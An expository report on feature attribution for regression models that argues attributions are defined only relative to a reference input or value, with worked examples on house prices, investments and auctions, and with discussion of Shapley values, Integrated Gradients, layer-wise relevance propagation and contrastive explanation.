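# Why explanations of regression models need a reference value

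## What does it mean to attribute a predicted number to its inputs?

A regression model is a function, usually fitted to data, that takes a description of a case and returns a number, such as the price of a house, tomorrow's temperature or the energy of a molecule. A classification model instead returns a category, such as "cat" or "no cat". Many regression models now in use are neural networks or large collections of decision trees, and nobody can tell from their parameters why a case received a particular number. Explainable AI develops methods for finding out. Much of the field concerns feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score equal to its share of one prediction, in the same units as the prediction. Hydrologists have used such scores to trace a predicted river discharge back to rainfall and temperature, and energy engineers have split the predicted consumption of buildings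 among features such as the number of floors and the year of construction. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner et al., 2021) reviews the subject and mentions both cases.

The share of a prediction attributed to each input depends on what the prediction is compared with. A house with a predicted price of 320,000 dollars can be more expensive than one neighbouring house and cheaper than another, and different features may account for each difference.

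Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be the features of one case and f(x) the number that the model f predicts for it. An attribution is a list of scores R₁, …, Rₙ, one for each feature. The methods discussed here explain a trained model one prediction at a time.

### Attribution and sensitivity

Attribution differs from sensitivity, which is how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. Sensitivity is measured by the gradient, the list of slopes ∂f/∂xᵢ. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model of the capital C that two investments produce in ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar produces more capital in x₂. Suppose an investor has put 100,000 dollars into x₁ and 1,000 into x₂. The final capital is 115,000 dollars,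 of which x₁ contributed 105,000 and x₂ contributed 10,000, so x₁ contributed more despite its lower sensitivity. The slopes are enough to decide where to invest next, but not to work out where the final capital came from.

When a function is nonlinear, its slope can miss an input's contribution altogether. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

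In a trained network, gradients and attributions can be almost uncorrelated. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three coupled equations that meteorologists use as a simple model of chaotic weather, and computed both gradients and attributions at 500 states of the system. The correlation between the gradients and the attributions from methods with a built-in reference lay between −0.08 and 0.02. It rose to at most 0.35 when the researchers compared only magnitudes. Lorenz-63 has only three variables, so these figures do not carry over to large weather models, but they rule out treating a gradient as an approximation of an attribution.

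Papers use the terms "local" and "global" in opposite ways. Ancona and colleagues call gradients "local" and contributions "global", because a gradient describes the model only near x. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) reverses these labels for a linear model. It calls the coefficient "global", since it is the same for every case, and the coefficient times the feature value "local". This report uses "sensitivity" and "attribution" instead.

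A slope describes f only at x, so it needs no comparison, whereas an attribution always divides up a difference between two outputs.

### The second point in the comparison

Sundararajan and colleagues trace the need for a comparison to the ordinary practice of assigning blame. Whoever blames an outcome on a cause has in mind how things would have gone without it. For a model, "without it" has to become a concrete number that can go into the function in place of the actual one. They therefore define an attribution from the start as relative to a second input. That second input is the reference input, written x̃ here; many papers call it the baseline. The model's output there, ỹ = f(x̃), is the reference value. An attribution is complete when the scores account for the whole distance between the two outputs:

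R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ = f(x) − f(x̃)

This property has many names, including completeness, conservation, efficiency and summation to delta. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), the paper behind the SHAP software, calls it local accuracy and writes it as f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ, where φ₀ is the reference value and each of the other terms belongs to a feature.

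Completeness matters more for some uses than for others. Someone who only wants the top label from an image classifier doesn't need it. It matters more in an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit data, because the customer pays the predicted amount. Letzgus and colleagues add that scores in dollars or kilojoules are meaningful only if they add up to an amount in those units. They also warn that completeness is easy to fake. Multiplying any set of scores by a suitable constant makes the total correct, but the rescaled scores are unlikely to be the true contributions.

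A single reference input is sometimes too arbitrary to compare against. One can instead compute an attribution against each of many reference inputs, together called a background distribution, and average the results. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026), a framework for explaining changes in business figures, recommends a single reference where a natural one exists, such as last month's or last year's figures, and a distribution where any single point would be noisy or arbitrary.

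### The linear case

Everything so far can be worked out in full for the simplest regression model, a weighted sum plus a constant:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Write down the same expression for x̃ and subtract. The constant b cancels, and what remains is

f(x) − f(x̃) = w₁(x₁ − x̃₁) + … + wₙ(xₙ − x̃ₙ)

The right-hand side is already a sum with one term per feature, so each feature's attribution is its term, Rᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ), which is the sensitivity to the feature times the feature's difference from its reference value. Letzgus and colleagues reach the same formula by choosing x̃ as a root point, an input at which the function equals zero, so that the scores add up to f(x).

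For a given x̃, this division is hard to dispute because it follows from three requirements. The attribution of a sum of functions must be the sum of their attributions, a feature must get no credit for a function that does not depend on it, and the scores must be complete. The model is the sum of a constant and n one-feature functions wᵢxᵢ. By the second requirement, only feature i can receive credit for wᵢxᵢ, and by completeness that credit is wᵢxᵢ − wᵢx̃ᵢ. The constant depends on no feature, so it adds no credit.

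People usually explain a linear model by multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value and reading the products wᵢxᵢ as contributions. These products are the special case of wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) in which the reference x̃ is zero. Because subtracting zero changes nothing, the zero is left out of the formula, and readers can't see that a comparison was made.

A small price model shows what hangs on this. In thousands of dollars, let

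price = 50 + 2·area + 30·garden

with the area in square metres and garden equal to 1 for a house that has one and 0 for a house that does not. A house of 120 m² with a garden has a predicted price of 50 + 240 + 30 = 320. The table divides this prediction against three references.

| Compared with | Area, garden | Reference value | Score for area | Score for garden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
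| All-zero input | 0 m², 0 | 50 | +240 | +30 | 270 |
| Average house | 100 m², 0.5 | 265 | +40 | +15 | 55 |
| A neighbour's house | 130 m², 0 | 310 | −20 | +30 | 10 |

When the reference is zero inputs, the area accounts for nearly all of the attributed amount. The remaining 50 of the 320 is unattributed because the model predicts 50 for a house with no floor space and no garden, though no such house has ever been sold. The area still contributes more than the garden when the reference is the average house, but only by 40 to 15. The area's score is negative when the reference is the neighbour's house, because the owner's house is 10 m² smaller, which lowers the predicted price by 20. Its garden more than makes up for that. The house, the model, the prediction and the sensitivities (2 per square metre and 30 for a garden) are the same in all three rows. Whether the area raises or lowers the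 price therefore depends on the reference, and an owner who hears only "area: −20" cannot tell which comparison produced it.

If half the houses in a dataset have gardens, the average house has half a garden, which may match no real house. Comparing a house with a background distribution of real houses and averaging the scores avoids this problem. A house with a garden gets a garden score of +30 against the houses without one and 0 against the houses with one, so its mean score is +15. In a linear model, averaging the attributions over a background always gives the same result as one attribution against the average input. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, prove the corresponding result for Shapley values, a method described below. For a linear model with independent features, each feature's Shapley value equals its coefficient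 times the feature's value minus its mean, that is, coefficient × (value − mean). In a nonlinear model, the average house and the background of real houses can give different scores.

### Why the task is ill-defined without a reference

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), climate scientists who apply attribution to neural networks, argue in *Carefully choose the baseline* that the need for a reference comes from the attribution task itself, not from the networks. It arises even in a linear model with no constant, y = Σ wᵢxᵢ. The products wᵢxᵢ are the correct attribution only for a reference of zero. Each reference x̃ has its own solution, wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ), and neither the model nor the prediction determines which reference to use. They conclude that attribution is an "ill-defined task" until someone specifies x̃.

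For a linear model whose weights are all nonzero, the reference can be recovered from the scores. Suppose an analyst reports scores R₁, …, Rₙ without naming a reference. Solving Rᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) for the reference gives x̃ᵢ = xᵢ − Rᵢ/wᵢ. Every list of scores, however the analyst obtained it, is therefore the attribution against exactly one reference input.

The constant of 50 left over in the house model can be shared out between the features so that their scores add up to the full prediction of 320. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) uses two such schemes to show that conservation, the requirement that the scores add up to the prediction, does not fix a unique division. One splits the constant equally among the features, which here gives 265 for the area and 55 for the garden. The other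 divides the whole prediction in proportion to the absolute size of the terms, which gives about 284 and 36. Both schemes still imply a reference house, though one that nobody would choose deliberately. The equal split amounts to a comparison with a house of minus 12.5 m² and minus five sixths of a garden, for which the model predicts a price of zero. The proportional split corresponds to a house of about minus 22 m².

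The plain products make sense when zero is a meaningful reference. In the investment model, zero means that the investor did not invest, so 105,000 against 10,000 is a sensible attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues allow for something similar in deep networks. When the output at the reference input is close to zero, the scores can be read as dividing the output itself, and the interpretation no longer needs the reference. But what zero means depends on the data. If we record area as square metres above 100, the same house model becomes price = 250 + 2·excess + 30·garden. Its prediction for each house is unchanged, but the product for area falls from 240 to 40. The attribution therefore depends on how area is recorded as well as on the model.

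People who build test cases for attribution methods also have to choose a baseline, even when they know the model's formula. *XAI-Units* (2025) is a benchmark of small models with known formulas, designed so that the correct attribution can be written down in advance and compared with each method's output. It defines the correct scores relative to a baseline, which is zero unless stated otherwise.

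Once the reference input is fixed, the three requirements above determine the scores for the linear model. For models in which features interact, the scores also depend on how a method divides an effect that two features produce together, and the main methods divide it differently.

### Three ways to divide the difference

**Shapley values** come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group among its members. The score of feature i is

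Rᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S of features that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. Imagine the features switching one at a time, in random order, from their reference values to their actual ones; the score is the average change in the prediction when feature i takes its turn. The fraction in the formula is the probability that exactly the members of S have switched before it. The reference enters through v(S), the prediction for a hybrid input that takes the features in S from x and all others from x̃. With a background distribution, v(S) is the average of that prediction over many x̃. Some researchers, Aas and her colleagues among them, instead average over the cases that are plausible given the known features, which matters when features are correlated. Exact computation requires v for all 2ⁿ sets, so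 beyond about 20 features analysts resort to sampling or to shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

**Integrated Gradients**, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, replaces the random orders by a straight line:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x̃ + α(x − x̃) ) dα

The method averages the slope for feature i along the line from the reference input to the actual one, then multiplies that average by the distance the feature moves. The reference determines both where the line starts and how far the feature moves. By the chain rule, the features' contributions at each point on the line add up to the rate at which f changes there. Integrating that rate along the line gives f(x) − f(x̃), so the method satisfies completeness. It also works for the flat function from earlier. Between 0 and 2, the slope is 1 for half of the way and 0 for the other half, so the average is ½, and multiplying it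 by the distance of 2 gives the full change of 1.

For a linear model, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give feature i the attribution wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ), because a feature's effect is the same whatever order the features change in and at every point on the line from the reference to the input. The role of the reference is easier to see when features interact. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example f = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1). Against the reference (0, 0), both methods give each feature ½, because the product stays 0 unless both features change. Against (1, 0), both give 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because only x₂ differs between the reference and the input.

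The two methods can also give different attributions for the same reference. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at (1, 3) with reference (0, 0). Along the straight line between these points, x₁ is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients assigns it the entire output of 1. In the random-order scheme, the minimum rises from 0 to 1 when the last feature switches, and each feature is equally likely to be last, so each gets ½. They call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

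**Layer-wise relevance propagation**, or LRP, the method that Bach and colleagues introduced, works only on models with a layered structure, above all neural networks. It starts with the prediction f(x) at the output and hands it back from each layer to the one below, until it reaches the inputs:

Rⱼ = Σₖ ( zⱼₖ / zₖ ) · Rₖ, with zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ

Here aⱼ is the activation of neuron j, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to neuron k in the layer above, and zₖ is the total input to k. Each neuron passes its relevance down to the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed to its input. This is the basic rule of the family, but others weight positive and negative contributions differently.

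LRP depends on a reference even though no x̃ appears in its formula. The house model, treated as a single-layer network, shows this. If the constant receives a share of the output, the 320 divides into 50 for the constant, 240 for the area and 30 for the garden, as in the first row of the table. If it receives no share, area and garden divide the full 320 in the proportion 240 to 30, which gives the same 284 and 36 as the house with negative floor space. In a deep network the comparison with a reference is harder to see because it is made separately at every neuron. Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, derive propagation rules of this kind by choosing, for each neuron, a root point at which its relevance is zero. A different root point yields a different rule, so choosing an LRP rule also means choosing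 a reference, though that reference need not correspond to any single input.

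## Why does a predicted number need a stated comparison more than a predicted class does?

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients need a reference whether f(x) is a price or a classifier's score for "cat". Letzgus and colleagues nevertheless argue that users of a regression model have to name the reference, while users of a classifier can often leave it unsaid. A cat classifier computes a score and outputs "cat" when the score is above a threshold, usually zero. Someone who asks why it output "cat" wants to know why it didn't output "not a cat", so explaining why the score is above the threshold answers the question.

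A predicted energy of 2,500 kJ/mol has no class boundary to compare it with. A chemist might ask why the model predicts 2,500 rather than 1,000, 2,400 or zero, and the task gives no reason to prefer one of these questions over the others. Mamalakis and colleagues reached the same view in climate research, where they argue that the user's choice of baseline sets the comparison in regression, as class boundaries do in classification.

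### Contrastive questions

Philosophers of science call "why P rather than Q?" a contrastive question, and Q its foil. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and points out that the wording of a question often leaves the alternatives open, so the context has to fix them. For example, "Which one do you want?" is about apples if the speaker is carrying a basket of apples.

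The choice of foil can change which cause we should cite. Lipton's *Making a Difference* uses the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why there was a famine this year rather than in other years. It does not explain why the famine struck India rather than other countries that had the same drought, but the government's failure to store enough food might. Khalifa, who holds that explanation is contrastive, distinguishes asking why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry from asking why Jane did well in chemistry rather than in biology.

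An explanation of why P happened rather than Q may not explain why P happened rather than some other foil, even if P rules out both. If a race took place at high altitude, that may explain why Johnson beat Christie, who runs badly in thin air, but not why Johnson beat Williams, who is also a high-altitude specialist. Lipton makes this point against a view he associates with the philosopher Dennis Temple, that the foil adds nothing because we explain P on its own and then observe that P ruled out Q. If that were right, Lipton argues, any explanation of P would work equally well against every foil that P rules out. Attributions also change with the foil. In the house price model above, the area of the same house scored +40 against the average house and −20 against the neighbour's.

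Lipton's reason for naming a foil, instead of asking "why P rather than not P?", largely explains why predicted numbers are harder to explain than predicted classes. He points out that the things we want explained are usually specific, so their negations are very general. Johnson could have lost in many ways, and we cannot say what would have been different if he had lost until we know to whom. A yes/no classifier avoids this problem because "not a cat" is a single outcome. For a predicted price of 1,200 dollars, "not 1,200" covers every other price, and the features that lift the price above 1,000 need not be the ones that keep it below 1,300.

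A foil also holds part of the background fixed. When we compare India this year with India last year, everything that stayed the same drops out of the explanation. Likewise, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values computed against a single reference input both give a score of zero to any feature that has the same value in x and x̃. If an owner compares a house with another in the same street, these methods attribute none of the difference in price to the street.

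In conversation, people seldom state their foil, the alternative they are asking about. When asked why he robbed banks, Willie Sutton is said to have replied that the money was there. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed at all. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) tell this story in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* and test how listeners work out which foil a questioner means. They gave 200 people 15 short scenes, in one of which Sally opens a window in a hot room. One group read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose, from three options, what the questioner had in mind. Other groups judged what was likely to happen next, which alternative was closest to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. The choices of foil correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened instead (0.82), compared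 with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for prior expectation.

People guess the foil by thinking about what else could plausibly have happened. Attribution software instead uses whatever reference its formula or settings contain. Language models can guess, but the four that Besch and Gerstenberg tested, including GPT-5.2, picked the most popular human answer in only 5 to 12 of the 15 scenes. The participants and the models also had only three options, far fewer than the values a price can take.

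The reference value that software uses can poorly match the one people have in mind. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) interpret Shapley values in their common form as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the average prediction. They object that there may be no case with the average outcome, so nobody who knows the subject would have expected it. In a town where flats cost about $200,000 and villas about $900,000, the average may be $550,000 even though no home has that price.

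### How much a number can tell

Letzgus and colleagues give another reason why regression needs a stated reference. They write that a real-valued prediction typically contains more information than a predicted class, especially when the signal-to-noise ratio is high. This ratio is the variance in the target that the inputs can predict, divided by the variance they cannot. They do not derive the claim, but a textbook case can illustrate it.

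Suppose that the prediction and the true value follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and that the model predicts everything that is predictable. Let R² be the share of the target's variance that the model accounts for. Before seeing the prediction, we know the target only to within its overall standard deviation σ. Afterwards the remaining uncertainty is σ·√(1 − R²). The information gained, in bits, is the number of times the uncertainty has halved:

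information = ½·log₂(1 + SNR) = −½·log₂(1 − R²)

| R² | Signal-to-noise ratio | Information (bits) | Remaining uncertainty | Distinguishable levels, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 71% of σ | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.7 | 32% of σ | 3 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 3.3 | 10% of σ | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 6.6 | 1% of σ | 100 |

A yes/no class gives at most 1 bit, and only if the two classes are equally common and the classifier is always right.

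The last column, 2 to the power of the number of bits, estimates how many levels of the target the prediction can separate. With two levels, the question "why this one?" has one natural reading, because there is only one alternative. With ten, a user can sensibly ask why the model predicted this level rather than any of the other nine. The climate network of Mamalakis and colleagues has an R² of about 0.99, and the network that Higgs and colleagues trained on the Lorenz-63 equations has one of 0.9999. Neither target is exactly Gaussian, but the formula suggests about ten levels for the first and about a hundred for the second.

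The calculation also shows that regression models don't always give more information than classifiers. An image classifier with 1,000 classes can give up to log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, more than any model in the table. A regression model with an R² of 0.5 gives less information than a good yes/no classifier. The amount of information indicates how many contrasts are worth asking about, and accurate regression models have many more of them than a yes/no classifier.

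### Distant references and coarse effects

A predicted number can also be compared with values close to it or far from it. A house worth 320,000 dollars can be compared with one worth 310,000 or with an empty plot, and the distant comparison tends to make the details hard to see. Against an all-zero input, the area of the 120 m² house scored +240 and its garden +30. The neighbour's house of 130 m² without a garden would get +260 and 0. Area has by far the largest score in both explanations, so a reader who sees them as two bar charts will mostly learn that floor space makes houses valuable.

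Lipton has a good example of why a complete list of causes is unhelpful. A car is belching thick black smoke, and its owner is told every cause of the smoke. Most of these causes also make the car run normally, so removing one might only stop the engine. The owner would do better to ask why the car is smoking instead of running normally.

Letzgus and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. They compared its prediction for a 96-year-old with several reference ages. All the features of the face contributed to the higher prediction when the reference age was 10, but the explanation concentrated on the area around the eyes when it was 80.

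In a linear model, a distant reference makes fine effects hard to see, but subtraction can still recover them. Subtracting the neighbour's scores from the owner's gives 240 − 260 = −20 for the area and 30 − 0 = +30 for the garden, exactly the attribution of the owner's house against the neighbour's. Subtraction can fail when features interact. The earlier function f = x₁·x₂ is 1 at (1, 1) but 0 at (1, 0). Measured from (0, 0), the scores are ½ and ½ at (1, 1) and 0 and 0 at (1, 0). Subtracting them gives ½ to each feature, whereas comparing the two points directly gives the whole change to x₂. A user who wants a comparison between two nearby points has to compute it directly, because their explanations against a distant reference may not contain it.

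### Contrasts smaller than the error

Moving the reference closer helps only up to a point. Suppose the house model typically misses the selling price by 25,000 dollars. It predicts 320,000 for the owner's house and 310,000 for the neighbour's, and the scores of −20 thousand and +30 thousand correctly account for the gap of 10,000 between the two predictions. But the neighbour's house may well sell for more. As Lipton notes, asking "why P rather than Q?" assumes that P happened and Q did not. If the owner's house is not worth more, the scores explain only why the model's predictions differ.

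The relevant error is the error in the difference between two predictions. If the errors of the two predictions are independent and similar in size, the typical error in the difference is √2 times that of a single prediction, or about 35,000 dollars here. The error in the difference is smaller if the model tends to be wrong in the same direction for both houses.

The differences that Mamalakis and colleagues explained were well above their network's likely error. The network reads a map of one year's temperatures in a climate simulation and estimates the global mean temperature with natural fluctuations averaged out. It was off by 0.068°C on average in testing, so a difference between two of its predictions would have a typical error of about 0.1°C under the same assumptions. They compared the prediction for 2022 with four references, and the differences were 15.4, 1.3, −0.3 and −2.6°C. Even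 the smallest is about three times the likely error. If the predictions for two years differed by only 0.05°C, the method would still produce a map of the regions "responsible", but the map might have no bearing on the climate.

A test error covers only inputs like those in the test set, and a reference may lie far outside it. The first of the four climate references was a map with 0°C everywhere, which resembles no year in the data. An experiment by Letzgus and colleagues shows how unreliable predictions can be on such inputs. They trained two versions of a network that predicts the energy needed to break a molecule into its atoms. On ordinary molecules the two were about equally accurate, with mean errors of 0.017 and 0.015 electronvolts. The dataset contains only molecules in their relaxed shape, but the researchers then stretched one bond of a molecule by 0.4 ångström. One version predicted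 an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts and the other 2.46, a difference of about 60 times the test error. Complete attributions of the two changes would have different totals, and at most one of them could be right about the molecule.

Comparing the contrast with the error can rule out an explanation as an account of the world but cannot confirm one, because the scores may not reflect the world even when the contrast is large and the error is tiny. Higgs and colleagues used the known equations of the Lorenz-63 system to calculate what the explanations should be if their network had learned the true dynamics. The network's explanations agreed least with these calculations in the calm regions, where its forecasts were best. Small errors do not grow there, so a network can use the inputs wrongly and still forecast well.

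None of this matters to someone asking about the model itself. If an insurer charges exactly what its model predicts, a ten-dollar difference between two quotes changes what the customer pays, so an explanation of that difference describes something real.

### Why a threshold is no substitute

Since classifiers come with a boundary, we could turn the regression problem into a classification problem. For example, we could train a classifier to predict whether the price is above 1,000 and explain that prediction, instead of explaining a predicted price of 1,200. Researchers often treat age prediction similarly, sorting faces into age ranges.

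Letzgus and colleagues illustrate the problem with an auction that has a base price of 1,000. If P is the price, the functions P, tanh(P − 1000) + 1000 and P²/1000 all cross 1,000 at the same point, so for positive prices they support the same yes/no decision. But at a price of 2,000, they equal 2,000, about 1,001 and 4,000. Yes/no labels record which side of 1,000 a price is on but not how far away it is, so the classifier's score need not resemble the price.

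To see the effect on an explanation, suppose that two features together raise the price from 1,000 to 1,200, one by 190 and the other by 10, regardless of order. The Shapley values against the reference of 1,000 are then:

| Function explained | Output at P = 1,200 | Score of the larger feature | Score of the smaller feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,200 | 190 | 10 |
| tanh(P − 1000) + 1000 | 1,001 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
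| P²/1000 | 1,440 | 418 | 22 |

The squared function inflates the amounts but keeps their ratio of 19 to 1. The tanh function loses the ratio because either feature alone is enough to push it to its ceiling. Whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, so averaging over the two orders splits the credit equally. An equal split is a reasonable answer to "why is the price above 1,000?", since either feature would have been enough, but a bad answer to "where did the extra 200 come from?"

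The classifier's scores are also not in dollars, so the user can't divide up the money with them. The threshold of 1,000 is itself a reference that the user chose. Asking about 950 instead would require another classifier, whereas with the regression model the user only has to change ỹ in f(x) − ỹ.

### Classifiers need references too

Classifiers sometimes need a stated comparison too. A classifier's score is a real number, and one could ask why it is 4 rather than 3. People rarely do, because the score has no familiar unit. Letzgus and colleagues observe that users mostly look at classifier attributions as a heatmap or a list of the most important features, and that benchmarks usually check only which features rank highest. But some classifiers output a number that people care about. If a bank sets interest rates by the predicted probability of default, a customer rated at 8% will want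 to know why it is not 5%. Both figures are far below 50%, so the boundary between "will default" and "will repay" does not help. Users who treat a classifier as a regression model in this way need to state a reference value.

With more than two classes, users also have to name a foil. The features that distinguish a cat from a dog are unlikely to be the ones that distinguish it from a car, and each pair of classes has its own boundary. In the usual design, adding the same constant to every class's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the score for "cat" is meaningful only in comparison with the others. A classifier with 1,000 classes has 999 possible foils for every answer, but they form a finite list that anyone can read.

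A classifier's explanation can also depend on the baseline, so Mamalakis and colleagues are too optimistic when they say that a single baseline "should suffice" in classification, provided that it contains no information about the class. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, agree that a classifier's baseline should be neutral, so they place it on the decision boundary, where the network is undecided between classes. But many inputs lie on that boundary, and they warn that using different ones as the baseline can lead to very different attributions. They cite studies of brain scans and everyday photographs in which a classifier's explanations changed with the baseline. In one comparison they describe, Sturmfels and colleagues tried blank, noisy and blurred images, among others, and found none that was best. Morasso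 and colleagues propose an algorithm that searches the boundary for a suitable baseline for each input, but they have tested it only on synthetic data.

The decision boundary of a yes/no classifier determines the reference value ỹ but not the reference input x̃, while in regression neither is determined in advance.

The difference between a predicted class and a predicted number is one of degree. We can get from one to the other in small steps, from "over 50 or not" to ten age ranges, then to a hundred classes one year wide, and finally to an age in years. With a hundred classes, the question "why 50 rather than not 50?" is already nearly as vague as it is for a number. Some predicted numbers also have an obvious reference. For a company's predicted profit, it is zero, which separates profit from loss and is as natural a boundary as any in classification. The argument of Letzgus and colleagues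 is strongest for an accurate model of a quantity with no obvious reference, like a house price or a person's age predicted from their face, where a user can ask many different questions and the task gives no reason to prefer one.

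## Does naming a reference value settle the explanation?

Suppose the owner of the 120 m² house with a garden asks why the model predicts 320,000 dollars rather than a reference value of 310,000. The neighbour's house from the earlier comparison has a predicted price of 310,000 dollars, and against that house the area scores −20,000 and the garden +30,000. But the model also predicts 310,000 dollars for a house across the street with 115 m² and a garden, and against that house the area scores +10,000 and the garden 0. Both explanations add up to the 10,000 dollar difference, but the area lowers the predicted price in the first and raises it in the second.

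The owner named a reference value, the output ỹ, but the formulas need a reference input, the house x̃. Letzgus, Müller and Montavon (2024) note in *XpertAI* that each reference input has its own reference value, so choosing a house also fixes a price. But the owner's price doesn't determine a single house. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* that even a single-layer network with two or more continuous inputs gives the same output for infinitely many combinations of input values.

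In a linear model, the reference value fixes only the total of the scores, not how it is divided among the features, because any scores with the right total are the correct attribution against some reference input. For example, scores of 4 for the area and 6 for the garden are correct against a reference house of 118 m² with four fifths of a garden, for which the model also predicts 310.

### One auction, several answers

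Letzgus and colleagues build the reference value into the function. Instead of f(x), they explain

g(x) = f(x) − ỹ

and look for a root point of g, which is any input whose prediction is ỹ. The subtraction alone changes nothing. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients use only differences between outputs, and the constant ỹ cancels from those. An analyst who explains g against the old reference input gets the old scores, with the old total. The explanation changes only when the analyst moves to one of the root points of g, and there may be many.

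Their example is the auction with a base price of 1,000. The highest bidder pays the amount of the bid, so with two bidders

price = max(P₁, P₂)

The base price is a reserve price of 1,000, so the seller keeps the item if nobody offers that much. The bids are 1,100 and 900, so the price is 1,100. Which bidder accounts for the 100 above the reserve?

With two bids, each bid's Shapley value is the average of its effect when it switches first and its effect when it switches second.

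| Reference bids | Price there | Only bid 1 switched | Only bid 2 switched | Score of bid 1 | Score of bid 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1,100 | 900 | ½(1,100 − 0) + ½(1,100 − 900) = 650 | ½(900 − 0) + ½(1,100 − 1,100) = 450 |
| (1000, 1000) | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 | ½(1,100 − 1,000) + ½(1,100 − 1,000) = 100 | ½(1,000 − 1,000) + ½(1,100 − 1,100) = 0 |
| (1000, 0) | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 | ½(1,100 − 1,000) + ½(1,100 − 1,000) = 100 | ½(1,000 − 1,000) + ½(1,100 − 1,100) = 0 |
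| (0, 1000) | 1,000 | 1,100 | 900 | ½(1,100 − 1,000) + ½(1,100 − 900) = 150 | ½(900 − 1,000) + ½(1,100 − 1,100) = −50 |

Against (0, 0), bidder 2 gets 450 despite losing the auction, because without bidder 1 the item would have fetched 900. The other three rows have a reference value of 1,000 and a total of 100, but the total isn't split the same way in all three. In the last row, bid 2 drops from 1,000 to 900. That lowers the price by 100 if bid 1 is still zero and has no effect if bid 1 is already 1,100, so bidder 2 gets the average, −50.

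Letzgus and colleagues argue that only bidder 1 contributed to the seller's gain, since bidder 2 was unwilling to pay even the reserve price. The references (1000, 1000) and (1000, 0) give the same result. But attributing 150 to bidder 1 and −50 to bidder 2 is also valid if, at last year's auction, bidder 2 bought a similar item for 1,000 and bidder 1 stayed at home. This year's price was then 100 higher because bidder 1 more than made up for bidder 2's lower offer. A seller comparing the price with last year's and one comparing it with the reserve price both ask "why 1,100 rather than 1,000?", but they need different answers. Mamalakis and colleagues regard this dependence on the baseline as an advantage because it lets scientists use the same model to answer different questions.

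The root points in the auction are all the pairs of bids whose maximum is exactly 1,000. On a graph of the two bids, they form two line segments that meet at (1000, 1000). The scores are 100 and 0 at every root point where bid 1 is 1,000. Where bid 2 is 1,000, the scores move from 100 and 0 to 150 and −50 as bid 1 falls from 1,000 to 900, and remain 150 and −50 for lower values of bid 1.

### Choosing among the root points

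An analyst who has only the number 1,000 needs a rule for picking a root point. One obvious candidate is to pick the root point nearest to x. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* describes a good root point as one that removes whatever caused the output but otherwise stays as close as possible to the original. For a picture of a building, it would be the same picture with only the building blurred. In the auction, the nearest root point is (1000, 900), where bidder 1 offers 100 less and bidder 2 offers the same as before. Bidder 1 then gets a score of 100 and bidder 2 gets 0.

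But which input is "nearest" depends on the units of the features. In the house model, with area in square metres, the nearest input with a price of 310 has 119.98 m² and two thirds of a garden. The explanation then attributes 9.96 of the 10 to the garden and 0.04 to the area. With area in hundreds of square metres, the nearest input has about 115 m² and nearly a whole garden, and the explanation attributes 9.78 to the area. Putting the features on a common scale removes the dependence on units, but the analyst still has to choose the scale.

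Using the nearest root point also biases the signs of the scores. The deep Taylor paper shows that the gradient at the nearest root points in the same direction as x − x̃. Multiplying slope by distance for each feature therefore gives no negative scores when the prediction is above the reference value. The paper presents this as an advantage, since its heatmaps are meant to be positive. But it means the explanation can never tell a house owner that a smaller area lowered the predicted price by 20 while the garden raised it by 30.

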